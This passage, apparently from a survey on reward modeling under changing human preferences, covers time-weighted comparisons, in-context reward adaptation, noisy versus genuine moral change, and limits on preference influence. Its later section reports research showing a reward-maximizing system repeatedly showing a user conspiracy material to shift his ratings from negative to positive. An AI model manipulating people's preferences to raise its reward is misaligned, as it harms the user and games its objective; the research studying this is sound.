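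Penalizing a language model for moving away from an earlier version of itself doesn't solve this problem either. *Controllable AI* (2026) notes that the penalty limits how far the model drifts but does not repair an outdated reward.

If developers have some recent judgements, they can give old ones less weight. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) gives each comparison a weight that shrinks exponentially with its age. For example, if 80 of 100 old comparisons and 30 of 100 new ones favour the long summary, it wins 55% of the time with equal weights. If each old comparison counts a tenth as much as a new one, it wins about 35%, much closer to the current 30%. This is also reweighting, but the information about the change comes from the new labels. In tests with simulated changes in preferences, the method did better than methods that ignored dates.

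Another option is to make the change visible to the reward model. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) has a model infer the current reward from examples of a person's choices included in its input. Like the warehouse sign, the examples turn a hidden context into an observed one, but the person still has to supply them.

People can change their answers without changing their preferences. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some questions within and across sessions. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, average inconsistency on a repeated question ranged from about 6% to 20% and was higher for harder questions.

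If someone chooses patient A at random 80% of the time in every session, the answers are noisy but the label distribution stays the same, so there is no concept shift. Giving recent answers more weight would only discard useful data. Keswani and colleagues found better evidence of real change when they fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The models' predictions agreed less as the time between sessions increased. The cause is still unclear, since some people seemed to have simplified their decision rules and others to have become less consistent.

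### When the agent can change the preferences

An AI system may influence what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) extends the MDP to include a person's cognitive state. This state determines how the person evaluates each action, and the system's actions can change it.

In their example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user named Bob. Bob would initially rate this at −100, but once it has influenced him, he rates it at +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, showing him the material three times earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. Over more than two steps, the best policy by this measure is to show it every time, even though Bob initially objected.

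Using only Bob's initial preferences would prevent this, but it would also lock them in. If Bob believed in conspiracy theories at the start, the system would keep showing them to him.

Adding Bob's cognitive state to the MDP's state gives a single, fixed reward function, and the change in his preferences becomes a transition that the system can cause. Carroll and colleagues point out that this doesn't settle which of his preferences should count. They compared eight objectives and found that each could encourage undesirable influence or make the system so cautious that it often did nothing.

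*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences. Such limits require a baseline for how the preferences would have changed without the system, and the appropriate baseline depends partly on the person's culture and stage of development.
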